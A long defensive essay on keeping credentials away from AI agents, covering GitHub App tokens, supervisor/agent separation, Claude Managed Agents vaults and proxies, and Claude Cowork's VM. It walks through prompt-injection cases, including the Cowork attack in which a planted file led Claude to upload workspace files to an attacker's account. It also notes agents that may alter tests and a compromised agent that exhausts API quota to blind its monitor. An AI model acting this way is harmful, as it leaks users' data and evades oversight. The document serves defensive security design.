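A *GitHub App* is an identity that a developer registers for a program. The owner of an account or organisation installs the App and decides which repositories and permissions it gets. The App has a private key and uses it to obtain short-lived tokens:

1. The program writes a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short statement containing the App's ID, the time of issue and an expiry time. GitHub's *About JSON Web Tokens (JWTs)* sets the maximum lifetime at ten minutes and recommends dating the issue time back by 60 seconds in case the two clocks disagree.
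2. The program signs the JWT with the private key. GitHub checks the signature with the matching public key, so the private key never crosses the network.
3. The program sends the JWT to GitHub and names the installation it wants to act for. It can also list up to 500 repositories and a set of permissions. As GitHub explains, these lists can only reduce what the installation already has.
4. GitHub returns an *installation access token*, which expires after one hour.
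5. The program keeps the token in memory and requests another before it expires. CNOE's *GitHub App Authentication for the GitHub Agent* (2026), from an open-source platform-engineering community, describes a component that does this five minutes early, which comes to about 26 tokens a day.

At step 3, the laptop's supervisor would request only read access to pull requests and workflow runs in its own repositories. Anyone who stole the token could read that data for an hour at most.

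The App's private key needs much stronger protection. CNOE lists it as never expiring, while a personal token lasts 30 to 90 days. GitHub warns that the key gives access to every account that has installed the App. If an operator replaces a personal token with an App but leaves the key where the agent can read it, a theft would do more damage than before.

GitHub recommends keeping the key in a vault that signs on request but never lets anyone read the key back. Microsoft uses this method for its Azure SRE Agent, where the vault signs the JWT and the agent gets no key material. The arrangement resembles OpenSSH's monitor and has the same limit. A process with permission to request signatures can obtain any number of tokens, so the operator should give that permission only to the supervisor's identity.

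GitHub also advises against installation tokens for apps that run on a user's device, because the device would need the private key. Registering a private App for one laptop avoids the worst case, which is distributing the key to strangers, but the key is still on the machine that runs the agent. On a laptop, a short-lived, read-only fine-grained token may be the better choice if every endpoint the supervisor calls accepts it. An App makes more sense on a server with a vault for the key.

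### Accounts, storage and launch

The supervisor is best split into two processes, a *poller* that communicates with GitHub and a *launcher* that starts the agent's container. The poller shouldn't control the container daemon, because it reads text written by strangers and control of the daemon amounts to root on the host.

hyperhive provides a good model here, even though it doesn't separate the GitHub token. Its core service runs without root privileges and asks a small root helper, hive-priv, for specific operations such as starting a container. The helper has no request for running an arbitrary command. It checks every container name against an allowlist, and the one host service it can reload, a web server, is fixed in its code. The laptop's launcher can be stricter still and accept a single request, to start an agent on a given job.

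A complete setup then has these parts:

1. **Three user accounts.** The poller, the launcher and the agent each run under a different operating-system user. The numbers matter as well as the names, because the kernel compares numeric IDs. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* includes a sample container that runs as user 1000, which on many Linux desktops is also the developer's own ID.
2. **A token that only the poller can read.** On Linux the token can go in a file with mode 0600 that the poller's user owns, inside a directory closed to everyone else. On a Mac it can go in the system keychain. A keychain protects against copied files, but a hostile program under the same account may still be able to ask for the secret, so the separate user remains necessary.
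3. **A different identity for the agent.** The launcher gets a one-hour token from a second GitHub App, limited to one repository, and passes it to the container. GitHub can limit the token to a repository but not to a branch, so the operator should protect the main branch. A proxy or a staged write could keep even this token out of the sandbox.
4. **A clean environment.** The launcher starts with an empty list of variables and adds the few that the agent needs. It also closes any open files and sockets, which a child process can otherwise inherit.
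5. **No token in arguments.** GitHub's *Keeping your API credentials secure* advises against putting a token on the command line. hyperhive's own tool can read a new token from standard input for this reason, since a token typed as an argument stays in the shell's history.
6. **No token in logs.** The poller logs the path, status and remaining quota of each request, but not the headers it sent.
7. **No token in mounts.** The container gets a fresh copy of the source code instead of the developer's working folder. Anthropic's list of files to keep out includes saved Git passwords, package registry settings and the login files for Docker and Kubernetes.

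Apache Magpie is a framework whose agents handle confidential security reports. Its *Secure agent setup* describes a wrapper that removes environment variables that look like credentials before it starts Claude Code. This is easier to add to an existing setup than starting with an empty environment, but it can miss a secret with an unusual name.

Magpie also shows why one kind of file restriction may not be enough. Claude Code's sandbox covers the agent's shell commands. The agent's built-in file-reading tool runs outside the sandbox with the user's own access, so separate permission rules have to keep it away from credential files. Magpie runs GitHub's command-line tool outside the sandbox so that the tool can read its saved login but sandboxed commands can't. This arrangement also requires blocking the subcommand that prints the token. Even then, the agent can use the tool to act on GitHub,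 and Magpie's developers name human confirmation as the main control on such calls.

Filters that remove tokens from logs may need updating because GitHub began introducing a new format for installation tokens on 27 April 2026. GitHub warns that software expecting exactly 40 characters may not handle the new tokens. A filter that looks for 40 characters could miss them or remove only part of one.

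The operator can test the setup by replacing the poller's token with a recognizable dummy value and searching for that value from a shell inside the sandbox. It should not appear in the environment, the process list, the mounted files or any logs the agent can open.

### Polled text as hostile input

On most public repositories, anyone with a GitHub account can comment or open a pull request. hyperhive's developers consider prompt injection through an issue, comment or README the realistic threat, because the attacker doesn't have to break into the container. Ordinary malware checks do little to prevent this. Anthropic notes that a GitHub connector can pass them and still load a poisoned README into the model's context.

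The poller is ordinary code, so it doesn't follow instructions in a comment. It can still do harm, for example by passing a comment to the agent as though it were the operator's request, inserting a branch name into a shell command, or opening a link. Three rules reduce these risks.

The operator lists the repositories to poll in a configuration file that only the operator can change, and nothing in a response from GitHub can add one. The list should hold GitHub's numeric repository IDs, because names can change. The poller should also skip pull requests from forks unless the operator has allowed them. Otherwise, any stranger could start an agent at the operator's expense by submitting code that fails its tests.

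Second, the poller copies only selected fields into the job it sends to the launcher:

| Field | Check before use |
|---|---|
| Repository ID | It appears in the operator's list |
| Pull request number | It is a positive whole number |
| Commit hash | It has only hexadecimal digits and the right length |
| Workflow run ID | It is a positive whole number |
| Test result | It is one of GitHub's fixed values, such as "failure" |

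None of these fields can hold a sentence. The job leaves out the title, description, comments, branch name and test log, which the agent can fetch from inside the sandbox with its own token. The agent may still follow an instruction planted in that text, but the instruction never passes through a process that holds the supervisor's token. It also doesn't arrive in a message from the supervisor, which the agent would have more reason to trust.

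The third rule is that the poller never attaches its token when it follows a link from polled content. If a comment links to an outside server and the poller opens the link with its usual headers, that server receives the token. If the link points to a private page on GitHub, the poller can become a confused deputy, fetching something the commenter isn't allowed to see and perhaps repeating it in a reply.

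GitHub's *Best practices for using the REST API* recommends that programs follow redirects and use the page links in the API's response headers. The poller can do both safely if it sends the token only to GitHub's API host, drops it when a redirect leads to another host, and checks that the repository ID in the reply is the expected one.

Polled text can also spread through alerts and logs. After the exercise in which Claude sent out an employee's AWS keys, Anthropic's staff posted the successful prompt in an internal Slack channel to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the staff added a marker string to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt. A poller that quotes a suspicious comment in a team channel creates the same risk, so an alert should give the comment's number and leave out its text.

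### Request quotas

If the poller makes three calls a minute for each of 10 repositories, it makes 1,800 requests an hour. GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API* lists a limit of 5,000 requests an hour for a user, so the poller alone would use 36% of that limit.

If the agent works through the same user account, it draws on the same 5,000 requests an hour. If it gets stuck repeating a command that calls GitHub five times a second, the two programs together make 330 requests a minute and use up the allowance in about 15 minutes. GitHub's separate limit on bursts probably wouldn't stop the agent sooner, since it allows about 900 simple reads a minute. For the remaining 45 minutes of the hour, GitHub answers the poller with errors, so the supervisor can't monitor the agent when the agent most needs watching. A compromised agent could cause this on purpose.

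A second personal token doesn't raise the rate limit, because GitHub counts requests from all of a user's tokens together, along with requests that apps make on that user's behalf. The supervisor needs a separate identity. A GitHub App installation has its own allowance of at least 5,000 requests an hour, which grows with the number of repositories and users to a maximum of 12,500. For organisations on GitHub Enterprise Cloud, the allowance is 15,000. Tokens from the same installation share its allowance, which is another reason to use separate Apps for the supervisor and the agent.

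The poller can also use less of its hourly allowance. Most GitHub responses include a tag that identifies the version of the data. If the poller sends the tag back on its next request and nothing has changed, GitHub returns a "not modified" reply that doesn't count against the allowance. If nine polls in ten find nothing new, only 180 of the 1,800 requests count. The poller gets more of these replies if it requests narrow results, such as the pull requests for one branch, and uses the same parameters every time.

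GitHub recommends using *webhooks* instead of polling. These are messages that GitHub sends to a program when something happens. A webhook needs an address that GitHub can reach, which a laptop on a home network usually lacks. An operator who uses webhooks should set a shared secret and check the signature on each message. Otherwise, anyone who finds the address can send false events.

The poller has to distinguish finding no failures from being unable to check for them. For some private resources, GitHub returns "not found" when the token lacks permission, so a lost permission can look like a deleted repository. hyperhive's developers describe another failure, in which GitHub reports no error but treats the caller as anonymous, with a limit of 60 requests an hour. They attribute it to sending the token in the format used by the code server Forgejo, although GitHub's documentation says that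 GitHub accepts that format in most cases. Each response includes the caller's remaining allowance, so the poller can raise an alarm if the figure is near 60 instead of 5,000. It should also record the time of its last successful poll. If that was more than a few minutes ago, the launcher should not start new agents.

### Files that the agent leaves behind

The files left in the workspace when the agent finishes are as untrusted as a stranger's comment, because the agent may have been compromised when it wrote them. Programs on the host may do more than display these files. Pillar Security reported in July 2026 that files written by a sandboxed coding agent can influence trusted tools on the host.

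The three startup flaws in Claude Code are examples of the general problem. The program processed input from a project folder before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic changed it to wait for the developer's answer before processing that input, and advises others to treat opening a project or loading its configuration like a request from the internet.

This fix only works if someone is there to answer, but a supervisor runs unattended. If it opens the agent's workspace on the host with a tool that loads project settings, either nobody is asked or the operator has set the answer to yes in advance. Git poses a similar risk because a repository's local configuration can name programs for Git to run. It is safest for the supervisor to run no developer tools in the agent's workspace under an account that can read the supervisor's token. To inspect the result, it can fetch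 the pushed commit into a new clone in a disposable container that holds no credentials.

Reading an agent's files can also expose secrets. hyperhive's dashboard can display files from an agent's state directory, where the agent could put a *symbolic link*, a file that points to another file. Without a check, the dashboard would follow the link and show a different agent's secret. hyperhive accepts only paths under two directories, rejects any symbolic link below them, and refuses files that aren't readable by every user, which excludes properly protected token files.

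The agent's written report deserves no more trust than its files. Anthropic warns of a similar mistake in multi-agent systems, where one agent's output gets more trust than a raw tool result because it came from the operator's own system. Instead of relying on the report to check a repair, the supervisor can use its own token to poll GitHub for the new commit's test result, which the agent can't alter on the way. Passing tests don't prove that the repair is correct, and the agent may have changed the tests, so a person should read the changes before merging them.

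## Claude Managed Agents: moving tokens out of the code container

Claude Managed Agents, which entered public beta in April 2026, is a service in which Anthropic runs agents for its customers. The supervisor is the customer's application, which starts each run, called a session, and chooses the model, tools and network rules. The developer with the laptop could have the launcher create a session instead of starting a local container. The first version kept credentials in the agent's container, and a redesign moved them out.

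### One container for everything

The service's main parts are an *agent loop*, a session log and a sandbox. The loop, which Anthropic calls the harness, sends the conversation to the model and routes the tool calls the model requests. The log records every message, tool call and result. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the first design put all three in one container. This was simple to build because the loop could edit files directly and the engineers didn't have to design interfaces between services. It was also fragile, because the session was lost if the container failed.

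The container also held credentials, and the code Claude wrote ran in the same container. To steal the credentials, an attacker only needed a prompt injection that got Claude to read its own environment. With the stolen tokens, the attacker could start new, unrestricted sessions and delegate work to them. Anthropic describes this as a weakness in the design and reports no thefts.

The new sessions could be unrestricted because whoever starts a session chooses its configuration, which sets the limits on tools and network access. A compromised agent with such a token could get around its own limits without breaking out of its container. Stopping the original session would not necessarily stop the new ones. A token that can start such sessions is a supervisor credential, and the code in the sandbox did not need it.

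### Moving the agent loop out

In the redesign, the loop runs outside the container and calls it like any other tool, passing a name and an input and getting text back. If the container fails, the loop reports a failed tool call to Claude and can have a new container built from a standard recipe. The session log is separate from both, so if the loop crashes, a new copy reads the log and continues from the last event.

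The security company Pluto Security (2026) examined the service during its first month and concluded that a compromised sandbox can't tamper with the log or reach the credentials stored outside the sandbox. The sandbox can still mislead the model, because the text it returns goes into the model's context. Keeping the log safe also depends on controlling the supervisor's own access, since the API lets a customer delete a session along with its history. Pluto Security advises organisations that need the log for investigations to archive sessions and restrict who can delete them.

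The redesign also shortened the time to first token, which is the wait between the service accepting work and Claude starting its response. Anthropic reports a drop of roughly 60% at the median and over 90% at the 95th percentile, among the slowest sessions. This came from moving the loop, not from hiding the tokens. Previously, every session waited for a container to start and clone the repository, even if it never ran a command. Now Claude can start work without one, and the loop requests a container only when a tool call needs it. Coding sessions probably gain less than these figures suggest, because they need a container almost immediately.

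### A Git push

Anthropic's original post is ambiguous about where the Git token ends up. The service uses the token to clone the repository at set-up and wires it into the local Git remote, so the agent can push without handling the token. That could mean the token sits in the repository's configuration file inside the container. The blogger hi120ki, in *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, described the tokens as embedded in the remote.

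In fact a proxy outside the container adds the token. The token never enters the container, according to *Managed Agents*, a reference from the beta's first months that is part of the *Claude API skill* Anthropic bundles with Claude Code. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) likewise says that GitHub tokens are kept in a separate vault, from which a proxy fetches them. The current network documentation fits this account, since attached repositories stay available even when the customer allows the sandbox no outside hosts. The set-up presumably wires a route to the proxy into the remote.

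A push then works as follows:

1. The application creates a session and supplies the repository's address and a GitHub token. The API never returns the token afterwards.
2. The service clones the repository into the container. The agent starts only when the clone is complete.
3. The agent edits files, commits the changes and runs an ordinary push command, which contains no GitHub token.
4. The request leaves the container and passes through Anthropic's Git proxy, which adds the token and forwards the request to GitHub.
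5. GitHub checks the token's permissions and accepts or refuses the push.

The application can replace the token while the session is running. The agent opens a pull request by calling a GitHub tool with a second credential from the vault. A complete repair therefore uses two GitHub credentials, and the operator has to limit both.

### A call to an outside tool

The second route uses the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a standard way for a model to call tools that an outside service offers. An MCP server is the program that offers them. Many such servers require OAuth, a system in which a user grants an application limited access without giving it a password. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* and the original post together give the steps:

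1. The application stores an access token in a vault, under the address of the MCP server that accepts it. If the application also supplies a refresh token, Anthropic renews the access token when it expires.
2. The application names the vault when it creates the session.
3. Claude requests a tool call, such as opening a pull request. The request goes to a dedicated proxy with a session token, which identifies the session but isn't the GitHub credential.
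4. The proxy uses the session token to find the right vault and looks for a credential that matches the server's address. If it finds none, it connects without one.
5. The proxy calls the outside service with the real credential.
6. The result returns to the loop, which passes it to Claude.

The loop never receives the real credential. This matters because the loop handles everything the model reads and writes, including any instructions a stranger has planted. A token that never reaches the loop can't accidentally end up in the model's context or the session log unless the outside service returns it.

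### Keys for command-line programs

The first release had no comparable method for a command-line program that needs its own API key. In June 2026, Anthropic extended vaults to environment variables. The sandbox holds a placeholder, and a component at the network boundary replaces it with the real key in requests to hosts the customer has approved.

The customer can also choose where in a request the replacement happens. Most services expect the key in a header. The body often contains material the agent is working with, so substituting the key there creates more chances for it to leak. If the customer omits this setting, Anthropic enables replacement in both headers and the body, so a customer whose service reads the key from a header should select headers only.

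The method works only for programs that send the key unchanged. AWS tools often use the key to compute a signature inside the sandbox, and a signature computed from a placeholder is invalid. A more serious problem occurs when a program exchanges its stored secret for a temporary token. The proxy replaces placeholders in outgoing requests but doesn't redact replies, so the new token reaches the sandbox in readable form. Anthropic advises customers to make the exchange themselves and store the resulting token in the vault.

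Customers can also write a *custom tool*. The agent describes the call it wants, and the customer's application makes it with a credential that never enters the sandbox. *Managed Agents* recommends this for services that the vault can't handle, noting that the application already holds the credential. But if the application uses its supervisor credential for the agent's requests, this can undo the separation between supervisor and agent, because a compromised agent can turn the application into a confused deputy. A custom tool is safer if it has its own narrow credential and checks every input, as Pluto Security also recommends.

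### What Pluto Security found inside the container

Pluto Security ran an agent whose network rules allowed only one outside host, then inspected the container. The agent ran as root, and gVisor separated it from the host machine. Attempts to bypass the egress proxy and reach the internet failed because the container had no direct DNS service (which translates host names into network addresses) and a firewall blocked direct connections. The cloud metadata address was also unreachable, which closes the route that exposed role credentials in AgentCore.

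The container held one readable credential, a signed JSON Web Token that identified the container to the egress proxy. Any process could read this token from an environment variable. The proxy refused the token when Pluto Security tried it from another container, so stealing it would give an attacker little direct access. Its contents were more useful, because they listed every host the sandbox could send data to. Pluto Security recommends replacing it with a token that reveals nothing.

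The list also contained six Anthropic hosts that the customer had not approved, including a staging server for unreleased software. The configuration the API returned to the customer didn't include them. An operator who relies on an egress allowlist needs to know about such additions, although their presence alone doesn't mean that an attacker could retrieve data sent to those hosts.

By default, all eight built-in tools were enabled and ran without approval, and network access was unrestricted. According to Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference*, environments created through the API still have unrestricted network access by default, while those created through Claude Studio now start with limited access.

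Pluto Security called the vault the platform's strongest security property. But its description of the vault largely follows Anthropic's published design, so its assessment is weaker evidence than the network tests.

### The dispute over narrow scope

Anthropic moved the tokens out of the container instead of leaving them there with narrower permissions. It calls narrowing the permissions an obvious mitigation but objects that doing so "encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token". Such assumptions may stop being true as models improve.

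Taken literally, the objection goes too far, because GitHub refuses writes from a read-only token however capable the model is. But a designer can misjudge how much someone could do with the actions a token does permit, as happened in a project called Airut. According to *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access*, the developer issued a token meant to give access to only two repositories, and Claude used it to create an issue in a third. GitHub lets any authenticated user, including an App, open issues in any public repository, so an agent could have published private data there. Claude at first wrongly blamed the App's organisation-wide installation.

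The Airut example also counts against relying on a proxy alone. The project's proxy filtered requests by URL, which wasn't enough to separate legitimate requests from harmful ones. Hiding the token from the sandbox would not have prevented the issue from appearing.

The main reply to Anthropic's argument is that the vault leaves some risk in place. According to Pluto Security's analysis, the vault removes the danger of token theft, but the tools the agent already has can still be misused. hi120ki adds that the vault can't narrow an OAuth token's permissions. If a Slack token permits both reading channels and posting messages, the vault can't limit it to reading, so the customer has to request fewer permissions when obtaining the token.

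| | Token inside the container | Token behind a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad scope** | An attacker can copy the token and use all its permissions from anywhere until it expires | An attacker can't copy it, but can use whatever permissions the proxy's rules allow while controlling the agent |
| **Narrow scope** | An attacker can copy it, but only for the few permitted actions | An attacker can only cause the few permitted actions, and only while controlling the agent |

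Anthropic's argument is strongest for the tokens that could start new sessions. The sandboxed code doesn't need them, so removing them doesn't limit the agent and is safer than restricting their scope, however narrowly. But the agent must be able to trigger the use of its own credentials, so the operator needs to give those a narrow scope as well as put them behind a proxy.

Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub* recommends granting the minimum permissions, and Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* warns that "Model behavior is not a security control". But the table in *Accessing GitHub* lists the broad classic "repo" scope for cloning a private repository. The earlier reference describes a fine-grained token with read-only access to code, which is a better choice for an agent that doesn't push.

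Customers can also restrict individual tools. In hi120ki's example for the workspace application Notion, the agent can read pages freely, must ask before creating one and can't delete any. These restrictions apply even when the underlying token permits more.

### Self-hosted sandboxes

Anthropic announced self-hosted sandboxes and MCP tunnels in May 2026, in *New in Claude Managed Agents*. With a self-hosted sandbox, the agent loop stays on Anthropic's servers and the tool calls run on machines the customer controls. The customer runs a *worker*, which polls Anthropic for jobs much as the laptop's supervisor polls GitHub. The worker authenticates with an *environment key*, claims a session from a queue, runs the commands Claude requests and sends back the output.

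Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* tells customers to keep the Claude API key, which creates sessions, off the worker's machine because the agent's tool calls could read it there. But the quickstart puts the environment key in an environment variable on the same machine. Unless the worker withholds that key from the commands it runs, a compromised agent may again be able to read a credential.

According to Anthropic's *Security model*, the environment key authorises its holder to poll one environment's queue and submit results to sessions. Someone who stole the key could therefore interfere with other users' sessions in that environment. Anthropic suggests separate workspaces and environments for groups of users that shouldn't trust one another. It also provides a secret for each session, which the worker can use instead of the environment key.

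Several hosting companies' guides describe using separate components to claim jobs and to run them. Daytona tells customers to keep the environment key only on the machine that coordinates the sandboxes. Vercel uses one component to start sandboxes and runs each session's commands in a new virtual machine. In the Agent Sandbox project on Kubernetes, a dispatcher claims each session and passes the session's identifier to a separate pod. These designs resemble the laptop's split between a poller, a launcher and an agent, although the worker in each sandbox still needs a way to authenticate.

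The customer also takes over much of the work that Anthropic's proxies do in the cloud version:

| Credential | Anthropic's cloud sandbox | Self-hosted sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API key | The customer's application | The customer's application, away from the worker |
| Environment key | Not needed | The customer's worker or dispatcher |
| Git token | Anthropic, which adds it through a proxy | The customer, who has to arrange Git access |
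| Keys for command-line programs | Anthropic's vault, with a placeholder in the sandbox | The customer, who can run a similar proxy |
| Tokens for MCP servers | Anthropic's vault | Anthropic's vault |

Git access works differently in a self-hosted environment because Anthropic's API rejects attached GitHub repositories there. A customer who copies a token into the sandbox instead loses the main benefit of the redesign. Some hosts offer a replacement for Anthropic's proxy. For example, Cloudflare's *Claude Managed Agents* describes one that can add credentials to requests without showing them to the agent.

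VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials* presents self-hosting as a way to let agents complete tool calls without holding keys. Self-hosting does this only if the customer also builds or rents a proxy that keeps the keys outside the sandbox, because moving the sandbox changes who controls the machine but doesn't remove secrets from it.

### MCP tunnels

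An MCP tunnel lets Claude use an MCP server inside a company's private network, such as one connected to an internal database. A Cloudflare connector opens an outgoing connection from that network, so the firewall doesn't have to admit incoming ones. Claude's requests travel back through this connection to a proxy on the company's side, which sends each request to the right server. Anthropic's *MCP tunnels* still lists the feature as a research preview.

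The tunnel gives the customer two more secrets to protect: a tunnel token and the private key for the encryption between Anthropic and the customer's proxy. Anthropic receives only a public certificate. Cloudflare carries the traffic and can see its timing and volume but can't read the requests.

A tunnel doesn't authenticate Claude to the MCP server at its end. If the server requires a token, the customer supplies it through the vault, as usual for Managed Agents. The database password can stay with the MCP server inside the company, while Anthropic holds only the token for calling that server. How much this protects depends on the server's tools. A server that runs any database query for anyone who reaches it gives a compromised agent nearly everything the password would. Anthropic's *MCP tunnels security* therefore recommends requiring OAuth on every server and limiting each server to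 the tools and data its purpose requires.

### Vaults shared across a workspace

The vault keeps credentials out of the sandbox, but it doesn't stop one user's agent from using another user's credentials. Anthropic warns in its console that anyone with API key access to a workspace can use the credentials stored there. hi120ki gives the example of Alice and Bob, who each store a Notion token in their own vault. Bob starts a session and names Alice's vault instead of his own. The agent can then read and change Alice's Notion pages, although Bob has no permission to do so in Notion.

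Nothing checks whether the person starting the session may use the vault specified for it. Neither user has stolen a token, and the proxy has worked as designed. hi120ki's remedy is to give only administrators access to the console and put a separate interface in front of the service. The interface identifies each user, lets them register only their own credentials and selects the matching vault when a session starts.

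A supervisor that creates sessions for several people has to make the same check. Its Claude API key allows it to attach any vault in the workspace, so a compromised agent that obtained the key could start a session with another person's credentials. Separate workspaces limit how many vaults one stolen key can give access to, but the key still has to stay outside every sandbox.

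## Claude Cowork: a host keychain and a token for each session

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work. It can read and change files in folders the user chooses, including by writing and running programs. Cowork's original design put the sandbox on the user's computer, which also holds the user's passwords and keys, whereas the Managed Agents sandbox runs on a server. The supervisor, the Claude Desktop application, runs on the host. Pluto Security describes a component, the sessions bridge, that starts an agent session when the user sends a task from a phone.

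Cowork sessions now run on Anthropic's servers by default, and only existing desktop deployments run locally, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*. The desktop design is closer to the laptop example because the supervisor, the agent and the user's credentials are all on one machine.

### The keychain and the session token

On the desktop, the code that Claude writes runs in a virtual machine (VM) with its own Linux kernel, filesystem and processes. The user's credentials stay in the host's *keychain*, the operating system's encrypted store for passwords and tokens, and never enter the VM. The VM receives a session token with reduced permissions. Anthropic designed this token so that revoking it leaves the user's own login intact.

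The session token serves the same purpose as the model API key in the laptop example. In Cowork's first version, the agent loop ran inside the VM and called Anthropic's API for each model response, so it needed a way to authenticate. Code in the VM may be able to read the session token, unlike the credentials in the Managed Agents vault, so the token relies on its narrow scope and short life for protection.

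Anthropic chose a VM partly because of who uses Cowork. Claude Code's users are mostly developers, who can judge whether a shell command looks dangerous. Office workers usually can't, so Cowork's boundary has to work without relying on users to approve exceptions.

### What the VM can see

In the first version, the VM mounted the user's chosen workspace and a folder called .claude, and Anthropic says nothing else on the host was visible. Anthropic's *Security and data handling*, which covers the edition for US government agencies, lists the attached folders, a scratch area, and read-only material such as skills and plugins. If a user attaches a single file instead of a folder, the application puts it in a separate read-only directory.

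A folder can be read-only, read-write, or read-write without permission to delete. Administrators can also limit users to attaching folders from an approved list. Anthropic advises them to leave the home folder off the list because it holds SSH keys, and Claude can read every folder on the list in all three modes. The application must resolve symbolic links before it compares a path with the list.

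If the mounted .claude folder is the one in the user's home directory, it also holds Claude Code's transcripts, which can contain secrets that a tool once printed. Any mounted folder can also preserve a planted instruction. Revoking the session token cuts off the current session, but the next session loads the same files with a new token.

Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms around the VM. Two work from outside the guest's kernel and should keep working even if the agent becomes root inside the VM. The guest enforces the other four, and Anthropic kept them minimal because it relies mainly on the first two.

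### Moving the agent loop to the host

Running the loop inside the VM had a security advantage because no process outside the VM could grant the agent an exception. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply the sandbox to each command, and a persuasive injection or a careless approval can get it to run a command unsandboxed.

The drawback was that Cowork stopped working altogether if the VM failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop into the desktop application and left code execution in the VM. If the VM fails to start now, Claude can still answer the user, work with files and help diagnose the fault, but shell commands return a message that the workspace is unavailable. By June 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* described this as the normal design, although organisations that had joined during the research preview were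 still waiting for the change.

Anthropic moved local MCP servers to the host as well. They were hard to audit inside the VM, and their dependencies tended to break when the VM updated. Some also had to connect to programs on the host, such as databases, and couldn't run in the VM.

| | First desktop version | Later desktop version | Cloud session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | In the VM | In the desktop application | In a sandbox on Anthropic's servers |
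| Code that Claude writes | In the VM | In the VM | In the same sandbox as the loop |
| Local MCP servers | In the VM, where possible | On the host | Don't run |
| Tokens for outside services | On the host | On the host | On Anthropic's servers, outside the sandbox |

Anthropic says that moving the loop had minimal security impact, because the VM still restricts which files and network addresses code inside it can reach. That is true of the code, but the agent's file tools and web fetches now run on the host, where the application's own permission rules, rather than the hypervisor, confine them. In the government edition, the file tools need the user's approval to read or write outside the attached folders. Nobody could grant such exceptions in the first design, and Claude Code's record suggests that users would approve most of these requests.

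The application that uses the keychain now also contains the loop, which handles text from strangers. In OpenSSH's terms, Anthropic moved part of the exposed child process into the privileged monitor. A bug in the loop could therefore endanger the user's credentials more directly than before. The tradeoff may still be reasonable for an office product that has to work every day, but "minimal" seems too generous a description.

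### What tool servers on the host can reach

A plugin's local MCP server runs as the user, as Anthropic notes in its documentation for companies that supply their own model provider. It therefore has the user's access to files and the network, and the VM's limits don't apply to it.

Any other program the user installs has the same access, and Anthropic treats local servers like those programs, leaving administrators to decide which ones to allow. But a local server, unlike an ordinary program, acts on requests from a model that may be following planted instructions. A hijacked agent can do little with a server that only looks up calendar entries, but a server that reads any file or runs any command becomes a confused deputy, giving the agent the access that the VM was supposed to deny it.

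A malicious server could also go after the credentials of other servers. Anthropic describes two methods of storing them:

- For servers that an administrator has configured, the application encrypts the sign-in tokens with the operating system's secure storage.
- For remote servers that come with a plugin, tokens from sign-ins outside the Code tab go into an unencrypted file on Windows and Linux and normally into the login keychain on a Mac. Any program under the user's account can read them.

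Plugins can also contain *hooks*, commands that run automatically at set points in a session. Hooks run on the host as the user and receive prompts and tool results. Neither the egress allowlist nor the administrator's tool policies cover the requests that hooks make.

Connectors to remote services are another way around the allowlist. In the government edition, the desktop application calls them directly, and the sandbox's egress rules don't apply to their traffic. An agent that can't contact an unknown web server might therefore still send a document by email through a connector. Anthropic limits this risk by requiring the user's approval every time the Microsoft 365 connector sends or forwards mail.

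Administrators can block individual tools, require approval for each call, or turn off local servers on managed computers. The government edition disables local servers that plugins declare. Stricter limits apply to the host credential for a company's private plugin catalogue. The application uses it only to fetch those plugins on the host, and never passes it to the VM or the model. It is a supervisor credential in the full sense because the agent cannot cause it to be used for anything else.

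### Files sent to an attacker's account

Soon after Cowork launched, researchers found a way to get files out through Anthropic's own API, a domain on the allowlist that Cowork had to reach to work. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) credits the discovery to the security company PromptArmor.

The attack began with a malicious file in the user's workspace, which contained hidden instructions and an API key belonging to the attacker. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and used the attacker's key to upload them through the API to the attacker's Anthropic account. The egress proxy checked the request's destination but not whose key it carried. Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, reported on 16 January that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was updating the VM.

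Keeping the user's credentials in the keychain made no difference, because the attack didn't use them. The attack needed a permitted route out of the sandbox and access to the files, which the agent had to have for its work. A keychain protects against someone else acting as the user, but it didn't stop the agent from using a credential the attacker supplied.

A credential proxy that only replaces placeholders would have the same gap. A request that already carries a working key has no placeholder to replace, so the proxy may forward it unchanged. To close the gap, the proxy has to overwrite any credential in the request or reject those it didn't issue.

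Anthropic groups this case with the exercise in which Claude sent out an employee's AWS keys, and says that in both cases the model's own defences had nothing unusual to detect. This is convincing for the exercise, where the user typed the instruction, but less so here, where the instruction came from a file and the user never asked for an upload. A classifier might have detected that mismatch, though nobody should rely on it to do so every time.

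### A check inside the VM

Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy inside the VM that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API. The proxy forwards a request only if it carries the session token issued to that VM, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something, because those fetches could also get around the allowlist.

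With this rule, the proxy no longer accepts a request just because the address is right. A hijacked agent can still call the API, but only under its own session's identity, so an upload should stay within the user's account. The outcome depends on what the session token permits and who can read the uploaded files.

Anthropic put the proxy in the VM because its servers can't distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other API customer. The attacker's key is valid, and uploading files with it is normal use. The information that the request came from a Cowork session and should carry that session's token is available only on the VM's side of the connection.

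This explains why the check can't sit on the API server as it stands, but not why it has to be in the guest. A proxy on the host could also recognise traffic from the VM, and it would be harder for the agent to interfere with. In the first version, Claude ran as an ordinary Linux user, so the guest proxy should stop a hijacked agent that has no special rights. But an agent that became root in the VM might be able to disable or bypass the proxy, and the destination filter wouldn't help because it allows traffic to Anthropic's API. Anthropic says controls inside the guest can be minimal because stronger ones outside back them up, but it describes no such backup for this attack.

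Another option would be to give Cowork its own API address that accepts only session tokens, and remove the general address from the VM's allowlist. Separate addresses are practical, since the government edition already uses its own for model requests. The VM also had less need to reach the API once the loop had moved to the host, but in the government edition the sandbox can still reach the service's address even when the allowlist is empty.

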